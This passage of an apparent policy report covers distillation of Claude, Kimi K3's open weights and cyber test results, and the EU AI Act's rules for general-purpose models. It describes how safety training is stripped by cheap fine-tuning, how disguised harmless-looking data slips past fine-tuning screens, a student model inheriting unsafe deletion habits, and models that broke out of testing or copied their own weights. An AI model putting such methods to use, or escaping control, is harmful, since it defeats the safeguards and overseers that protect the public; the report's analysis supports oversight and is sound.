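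A July 2026 experiment by the company CTGT supports the idea that a model can learn another model's skills without learning its restraint. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the researchers used a DeepSeek model to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The student model got better at finance, but on a separate set of sensitive questions, the researchers found no statistically significant sign that it had picked up DeepSeek's habit of answering selectively. The experiment covered only one pair of models and one subject, and it could have missed a small effect.

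Other behaviour does carry over. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises an April 2026 experiment by Dang and colleagues in which a student model acquired its teacher's unsafe habit of deleting things. The student showed this habit in 100% of tests, against 5% for the comparison. VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning* describes research at Anthropic which found that a teacher can pass on a trait, such as a fondness for owls, through data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, so it probably matters little for a Chinese model trained on Claude.

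The experiments do not show that student models generally inherit their teacher's safety, or that they generally lose it. A student learns what is in its training data, and the distiller chooses that data. If the resulting model is dangerous, somebody has to test it and add new safeguards, as with any other model.

### What a regulator could detect

Claude's weights were never copied during these campaigns, so monitoring the weights would not have detected the campaigns. Reviewing individual answers would not have helped much either, because most would break no rule on content. Claude is meant to help with tasks like fixing a spreadsheet or a programming error. The harm, if there is any, comes from collecting millions of such answers and training on them. Providers could refuse requests to reveal hidden reasoning, as Anthropic does, but a distiller can still learn from ordinary answers.

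Rules on access come closest to addressing these campaigns, because the provider can look for patterns across accounts. In February, Anthropic described a pattern of many similar prompts aimed at one skill, but that pattern disappears when Moonshot forwards real questions from its own customers. Identity checks would help against false accounts but would not have stopped SenseTime's purchases of conversations, since the people who wrote those prompts may have been who they said they were. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also considers bought conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

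H.R. 8283 would penalise the company that trains the student, however it got the data. Officials would still have to prove where the data came from, probably with evidence from the teacher's owner, and the student might be finished by then. Cutting the student's developer off from American chips could slow its next model but would not remove the existing one from use, least of all if the developer had published the weights.

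## Kimi K3 and the control of open-weight models

Moonshot AI, one of the companies Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. It was the largest open-weight model released up to that point, and officials in Washington began to argue about what they could still control.

### What Moonshot released

Moonshot released K3 as a hosted model on 16 July. On 27 July it published the weights for anyone to download, fine-tune and deploy, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, including 896 groups called experts. K3 uses only 16 experts at a time, but the computers running it must still store all the parameters. Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but said it beat the other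 models in its tests.

Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish K3's weights. Within days of the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own computers, so the model can be used much more widely than if Moonshot alone served it. According to Moonshot AI's release statement, *Kimi K3开放日*, anyone can use K3 for free in internal work or in products for end users. Other uses depend on the terms of its licence.

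### How far open models trail hosted ones

Just before the weights came out, Britain's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of how far open models lag in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a software vulnerability or breaking weak cryptography, the best open model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well as hosted models released four months earlier. The institute also ran The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute puts less weight on the simulation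 because it has fewer tests of that kind.

The open models were also cheaper. A full run of the simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts may accept a lower success rate.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then jointly tested the hosted version of K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same simulation along with ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average ExploitBench score for the leading American models.

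| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that took full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest hosted models completed it six or seven times. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, and K3, a downloadable model, did so about three months later. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

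These figures overstate the practical advantage of using a hosted model for an attack. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has since released GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Closed models have also improved. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that in every completed run, the two OpenAI models beat a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6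 Sol, which Moonshot had named in July as one of the two models ahead of K3, failed every time. If the lag stays at around half a year, an open model could match the two newer models in 2027.

### The dispute in Washington

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's answers and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was strong in general but weaker at hacking. Because of Anthropic's classifiers, Claude's answers would have contained plenty of ordinary programming and few exploits. This is plausible, but the test results cannot confirm it, since a developer that put little effort into the model's hacking ability would get much the same pattern.

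Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American ...". By early September he said sanctions were "on the table", and officials were reportedly considering making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter urging the government not to impose broad restrictions on open models. Some signatories would lose business under such restrictions, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that people run open models on, and Microsoft, which rents out computers.

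Their opponents also had commercial interests. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued that open models discourage investment in better ones and could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public utility. Stout replied that Ball cannot claim both that the best models are far ahead and valuable, and that free ones will destroy the reason to build them. Stout considers it ordinary competition if customers decide that the best models are not worth the extra money. This answers the worry about investment but doesn't address misuse.

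Anthropic sells access to Claude without publishing its weights, so it competes directly with K3. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless called open source a "red herring" in a 2025 interview, arguing that what matters is a model's quality and that someone still has to pay for the computers that run it. Anthropic's complaints about Moonshot concern false accounts and distillation, which it would object to even if Moonshot kept its weights private. Its support for a law that lets the government block unsafe releases is more relevant to open models.

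### The House chairs' report

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a joint report on their seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They examined how the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open models.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that these models help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day, and that one of them also summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American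 companies use these models.

The chairs compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment despite official warnings, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think AI models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

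The comparison is weaker on spying. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But a flaw in the weights would remain. In September 2025 CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely to obey an attacker's malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. A company that uses such an agent to read customers' emails has reason to worry about this wherever the server is.

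The chairs also warn about hackers. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. But the lag in their own example is five months, close to Barry's estimate. The danger of the capabilities that become openly available after the lag has changed more than the lag itself.

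Their other example comes from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool built in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek offers its models as downloads and through its own API, so closing an account would have helped only if the attacker was using the API.

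The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American open-weight programme, systematic tests of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", in effect a list of the models inside a product.

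### How well safeguards survive retraining

The chairs say that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would take a few thousand dollars of computing. Doing the same to an earlier model took even less. In the 2023 paper *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Training a model to refuse changes how it responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a little further training can make it answer again.

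Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can modify the model as an attacker would and find out what the attacker would gain. Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in August 2025 in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The model had a web browser for the biology work, and its hacking ability was developed on competition challenges. The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

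This is much better evidence than a test of whether the original model refuses harmful requests. But it shows only what one skilled team could achieve in 2025. Someone with better training methods might get more out of the same weights in 2027, and OpenAI can't reverse the release.

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The filtered models resisted relearning this material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for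 training.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might find what its developer had filtered out. The models were also far smaller than K3, and filtering is less suited to hacking than to biology.

Methods for protecting a finished model have done worse. Che, Casper and colleagues found in 2025 that they could reverse leading "unlearning" methods, which aim to erase a subject from a trained model, within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks during training to build in resistance, and reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps. Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues defeated this method and a similar one with small changes to the attack. In some cases, shuffling the fine-tuning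 data differently was enough. A regulator should therefore not accept a developer's claim that its safeguards are permanent until outsiders have tried to break them.

### Fine-tuning as a hosted service

Some companies fine-tune their hosted models on customers' data without handing over the weights. They can screen the data beforehand, test the fine-tuned model, and filter its answers. Someone who retrains K3 on rented computers faces none of these checks.

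The checks have a mixed record. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. They also found that training on harmless data could weaken safeguards by accident. Screening can catch openly harmful examples, so Halawi and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which each example looked innocent. After training on it, GPT-4 complied with 99% of their disguised harmful requests, and neither the data checks nor the safety tests they examined caught the problem.

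Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) think the weakness is fundamental to any system that judges one example or one answer at a time. They designed attacks in which every piece was harmless, and they demonstrated these attacks on OpenAI's service.

A provider can instead examine the whole fine-tuning job. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data and let it question the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified 56% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if ten of a provider's 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch five or six and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. That is manageable if people review the flagged jobs, but unacceptable if the provider automatically bans the customers who submitted them.

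A provider that misses an attack can still delete the altered model later and check its records for other customers who made the same attack. That makes hosted fine-tuning safer than publishing the model, even with imperfect screening, as long as the model is not available elsewhere. If a provider refuses to retrain an open model, the customer can retrain it without the provider.

### What governments can reach after publication

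Khawam's point that export controls need the right chokepoints also applies to other rules on published weights. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026), an essay written with two legal scholars, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. The answer depends on which users the government wants to stop.

A government could order hosting sites to remove K3's weights. When someone leaked Meta's original LLaMA weights in 2023, Meta got some copies taken down, but others kept circulating through file-sharing networks. K3 is harder to share because the file would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, but takedowns would still mainly stop casual users.

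The file's size also means that most people cannot run K3 at home. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 18 of them just to hold the model at that precision. Most users therefore depend on a cloud company, which gives regulators two opportunities to intervene. If a company runs K3 and sells access to it, it controls a hosted model just as Anthropic does, and a government could require it to filter requests and close abusive accounts without Moonshot's help. If a customer rents bare computers and installs K3 on them, the cloud company usually sees only a name, a payment and how much computing the customer uses. Identity checks would help investigators after an attack, but the cloud company could detect the attack only by inspecting its customers' private work. An attacker could also rent from a company in another country.

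Chip controls are better suited to slowing the development of the next model than to restricting the use of K3. A criminal running K3 on 18 chips would fall far below the threshold in the November rule on overseas data centres, and might have no link to a Chinese company.

Rules on government purchasing and commercial users would help reduce the dependence that worries the House chairs. Airbnb and DoorDash have lawyers, auditors and a good reason to obey, and a bill of materials would help them find Chinese models that their suppliers had renamed. But these rules would do little to stop hackers, who have no federal contracts to lose. Moonshot's licence may also influence large companies, but it will not deter someone already committing a crime.

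Moonshot could still keep its next model private, and the Chinese government could make it do so. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for openness in a July speech but also demanded security and control. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance them. China's draft export list exempts K3, which is already public, but a successor of the same size would need a licence before publication, though such licences are granted almost automatically.

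Stopping later versions would not recall K3, but it would matter more over time. Defenders gradually fix the vulnerabilities an old model can find, provided they have better models to look for them and companies install the fixes.

### Benefits and added risk

The strongest practical argument for open models is that defenders need them too. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion, and nobody could have withdrawn the model halfway through, an assurance Anthropic's customers did not have in June. UK AISI warns that open releases create a permanent risk of misuse, but it relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

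Open models also give smaller organisations a choice. According to an essay in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model or depend entirely on an expensive hosted one, so they would turn to Chinese open models if the United States shut down its own. The House chairs' evidence supports this prediction, since they found no American alternative that matched the Chinese models on price, performance and flexibility.

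To decide whether these benefits outweigh the danger, a regulator needs to know what a release adds to what people can already get. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called this "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and wanted researchers to measure it by comparing open models with closed ones and with older tools such as search engines, taking existing defences into account. By this standard K3 added something, because it got just over halfway through the simulated attack, while GLM-5.2 got only a third of the way. But K3 still fell far short of the full ability of the best hosted models.

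This standard can miss a large cumulative gain because every release raises the baseline for the next one. GLM-5.2 made K3 look like a modest step in July, and K3 would have done the same for Zhipu's stronger model in September. Each company could truthfully say it had added little, although in three months the best downloadable model had gone from stalling a third of the way through a simulated attack to building complete exploits. Reviewers can guard against this by also setting a fixed level of ability they consider too dangerous to publish.

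### Should pre-release review cover open models?

The review process that the White House announced in June was voluntary, and by October the government had not published the framework for it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unclear which models the process covered. An essay in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. Another Just Security essay rejects blanket export controls, which it says would do little about domestic misuse, and recommends judging each model separately.

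The case for including open models in pre-release review is strong, because a developer can't take back the weights once they are published. If reviewers miss a flaw in a hosted model, by contrast, the provider can fix it the next day. But there are serious objections. Small developers may not be able to afford long tests, and compulsory review could raise the constitutional questions that Vagle wants any licensing law to address in advance. A strict American process might also delay American models while Chinese companies continue to publish theirs.

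A review of open weights would also need different tests from a review of a hosted model. It makes sense to test a hosted model as customers will use it, with its filters and account checks. Reviewers should test open weights without filters, with the tools an attacker would add, and after a serious attempt to retrain them for harm, as OpenAI did. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, also recommends new standards and better preparation across society, which would help with models that no American reviewer can stop.

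K3 shows how little time reviewers may get. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, a week after K3 appeared as a hosted model and four days before its weights came out. They had run only a selection of their tests, and they had no authority over Moonshot. A cooperative developer could wait several months after the hosted release before publishing the weights. During that time, defenders could use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities, while the developer watched how people tried to misuse it and could still decide not to publish the weights.

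## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union already had binding rules for both hosted and open-weight models while officials in Washington argued about a voluntary review. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, works much like the EU's laws on toys or machinery. A company based anywhere in the world has to meet the law's requirements if it puts a product on the European market, and regulators can make it withdraw the product.

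### Models, systems and the companies responsible

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Suppose an American company trains a language model and sells access to it through an API. A firm in Lyon connects the model to a database of court rulings, adds a search page and sells the result to lawyers. The American company is the model's provider, and the Lyon firm is the system's provider. A law office that uses the tool is a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

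If the American company also offers its own chatbot, it provides both a model and a system, so it has to follow the rules for both. The European Commission, the EU's executive, takes the same view of AI agents, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and some kind of interface.

The model rules apply once a provider places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways to do this, including uploading the weights to a public repository, opening an API, copying the model onto a customer's servers and building it into a phone app. All of these make the company a provider under the AI Act, although American and Chinese export rules treated some of these routes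 very differently. A site that only hosts the uploaded file does not become the provider.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

### Basic duties and systemic risk

The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computation went into it.

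Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires a provider to test whether the model is dangerous.

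The Act requires safety testing only for models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese export thresholds. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation. *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules, lists some of the criteria, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

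The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and does not belong in the category, but not that its safeguards make the model safe enough to leave out. This rule is sensible because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's filters.

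Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the systemic risks they find. They must consider risks from the models' development as well as their use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers they run on.

### What the open-source exemption removes

Some providers of open-weight models are exempt from part of this. The table shows what remains.

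| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Same model under a qualifying open licence | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
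| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights along with information about its architecture and how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A ban on commercial use disqualifies the licence, as does a clause requiring companies with many users to buy a separate one. The provider may still sell optional support, and it may forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably not qualify because it attaches further terms to some uses.

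The Commission reasons that a provider who publishes the weights and a description of the model has already supplied much of what the documentation would contain. Publishing the weights reveals little about the training data, so the copyright duties still apply. The exemption therefore has less to do with safety than its name suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models are not exempt even if they publish them, and providers of smaller models have no duty to test them, whether or not the weights are public.

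### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission and member states accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, who are expected to examine dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

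A company that signs the code of practice can expect the Commission to check mainly whether it follows the code, although signing does not prove that it complies with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign have to show compliance in some other way and may face more questions. Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the option of making the code generally valid across the Union.

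### When a modifier becomes a provider

Thousands of people and companies retrain models made by others. Modifying a model can produce a new one under the Act, but the Act does not specify how much modification that takes. Under the guidelines, a modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the new training takes more than a third of the computation used for the original.

The Commission uses the same formula as BIS did to estimate training operations, 6 × parameters × tokens. Under this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after training on about 24 trillion tokens. A modifier would have to train the model on a further 8 trillion tokens to reach a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

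Now suppose someone retrains the model on 10 million tokens to stop it refusing harmful requests. That takes

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 operations,

about 800,000 times less than the line. Ten million tokens is also a generous allowance. It would cover 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, whereas the researchers who weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in 2023 needed only ten examples.

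If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. Even the lower threshold is almost 8,000 times the computation needed to remove the safeguards in this example.

The threshold applies only to companies or people other than the model's original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's existing duties continue. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the Commission may treat the hosting company as the modifier because it still controls the weights.

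### Why the Commission chose one third

The Commission wanted to spare the many European businesses that adapt existing models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a spokesperson as saying that a company making a small modification should not be "unduly burdened" with a provider's duties. A firm can also estimate its training computation fairly easily, while a significant change in risk is too vague to estimate easily.

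The Commission set the threshold as a fraction rather than a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. With a fixed number, a hospital that trained a large model on its records might become a provider, while a hospital that trained a small model on the same records would not. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to use a lot of new data, which makes the copyright duties relevant, and to change the model in ways its original provider could not have foreseen. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

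Its last reason contains the best defence of the line. If the original provider cannot foresee the effects of a huge modification, it can presumably foresee those of a small one. Removing refusals is an obvious example, so a provider of a systemic-risk model should test the effects of doing so before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The person who later removes the refusals escapes the provider's duties, but the provider should already have dealt with the danger.

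This defence does not work for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, because their providers have no safety duties. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Unless the Commission designates it, the model rules don't require anyone to test it for dangerous abilities, either before or after someone removes its safeguards.

The compute threshold also fits poorly with the Commission's principle that a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals can greatly increase that risk with very little computation. The guidelines call the fraction "indicative" and provide for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could in theory treat a smaller modification as a new model. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers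 become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they cross the threshold, and a company could reasonably rely on that.

The one-third threshold is also weak for large models. If training the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations, an outsider could use almost 10^26 more to modify it without reaching the threshold. That is nearly ten times the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch.

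### Tests based on capability or risk

The EU could instead compare a model before and after modification. Testers might measure how well both versions plan a cyberattack, and the modifier would become a provider if the score rose by more than a set amount. This would catch someone who trained a general model to write exploits. But it could miss the removal of safeguards. Good testers try to get past a model's refusals to measure its full ability, so the original and modified versions might score about the same.

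A test of risk would also measure how often each version agrees to harmful requests. Running a few hundred such prompts takes little work compared with a full safety evaluation. But harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals, so a hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes might find itself responsible for the model's safety. The law could let the hospital restore the safeguards before imposing any further duties.

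Another option is to base a modifier's duties on what they publish and why. Anyone who released a version deliberately trained to answer dangerous requests would take on duties for that change, but researchers could still make such versions privately. The July amendments already take a similar approach to sexual images. The test is whether a system foreseeably produces them without adequate safeguards, regardless of the computation used.

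The Commission could keep the one-third threshold for documentation and copyright, where the amount of new training is a reasonable guide, and add a risk test for companies that publish or sell modified models. Neither rule would do much about an anonymous uploader outside the EU, so the most useful change would be to require the original developer of a highly capable model to test a deliberately altered copy before publishing the model. The Commission has said that its approach may change and that it will look for other measures of capability.

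### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but companies whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model even before its release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

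The July amendments left the model duties unchanged. They delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027 or August 2028. They also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model. The Office can therefore examine both a company's model and the chatbot the company builds on it. The 10^25 threshold is under review.

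The AI Office started with few people, including 36 in its evaluation unit in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August, the office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

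By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had, whether these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and about computation, which the thresholds are based on.

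### What the Act adds to export law

Export law restricts who may receive a model, whereas the AI Act requires the provider to make it reasonably safe. If the Commission had learned of Amazon's jailbreak in June and already had its enforcement powers, it could have demanded the evidence, tested Fable 5 and ordered a fix without needing to sort users by nationality. It would probably have moved more slowly than Lutnick, whose letter took effect immediately.

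The Act also covers security on a laboratory's own network, which the American export rule did not. Unlike California, the Commission counts the theft of weights as a serious incident that providers must report even if nobody has yet been harmed. It treats a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control the same way.

How well these duties work depends on the provider's honesty and the regulator's expertise, and what counts as "adequate" security is open to much dispute. Still, the Act makes companies look for dangers before a crisis, which the June order did not.

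### Foreign providers and published weights

A Chinese company that offers a model in Europe has the same duties as a French one. If the company ignores them, the Commission can restrict its hosted service but may struggle to collect a fine if the company has no European assets.

A foreign provider can also clearly prohibit anyone from distributing or using its model in the EU. If a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. This gives regulators a company in the EU that they can hold responsible. However, the firm would have to document training it did not carry out, and for a systemic-risk model it would have to manage dangers it may not understand. Careful companies will probably avoid such models, while others use them quietly.

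Once the weights are public, the Commission can order the provider to withdraw the model but cannot recall downloaded copies. The provider of a systemic-risk model must still assess its dangers after release.

### Distilled successors

A company that distils a rival's model has made a new model rather than modified the rival's weights, so the one-third threshold for modifications does not apply. The company has a provider's duties if it offers the new model in the EU. Whether that model counts as a systemic risk is harder to determine.

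Under the guidelines, the developer should count the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token and generates 400 billion tokens, the upper end of Lambert's estimate for the campaigns Anthropic reported in February. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating them all adds 8 × 10^23 operations, or 8% of the 10^25 threshold. The student can gain valuable abilities from a teacher that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and still stay below the threshold.

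The abandoned American export rule would in some cases have counted the computation used to train the teacher model. The EU's approach is easier to apply, because a company distilling a rival's model rarely knows how much computation the rival used, but it makes computation a poor guide to the student model's abilities. The Commission can still designate the student because of its abilities, if it notices them. When a company distils its own model, by contrast, the smaller version can fall under the company's existing duties, because the Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly.

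### Models that stay inside the company

The Act is least clear about a developer that uses its strongest model internally for months before selling it, or never sells it at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital says that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.

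The Commission's guidelines lean towards early supervision. Under them, a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, and the provider should notify the Commission before training ends if the model will cross the threshold. If the company later releases the model, its duties to manage risk cover the model's whole life. A company that never intends to release the model could argue that it is still doing research and has put nothing on the market. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so the word "always" in the recital may not be enough to rule out that argument.

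The July intrusion at Hugging Face exposed a gap in the Act, because OpenAI was still testing the models that broke out. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高雅, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The EU could close the gap by applying the duties on testing, security and incident reports as soon as a developer starts using a highly capable model, even if it has no customers. That would be hard to enforce against a California laboratory with no product in Europe, because the Commission's strongest threat is to shut a company out of the European market.

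## The espionage campaign run through Claude

Testing a model before release, which the EU requires for the most capable models, only partly predicts what customers will do with it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI model.

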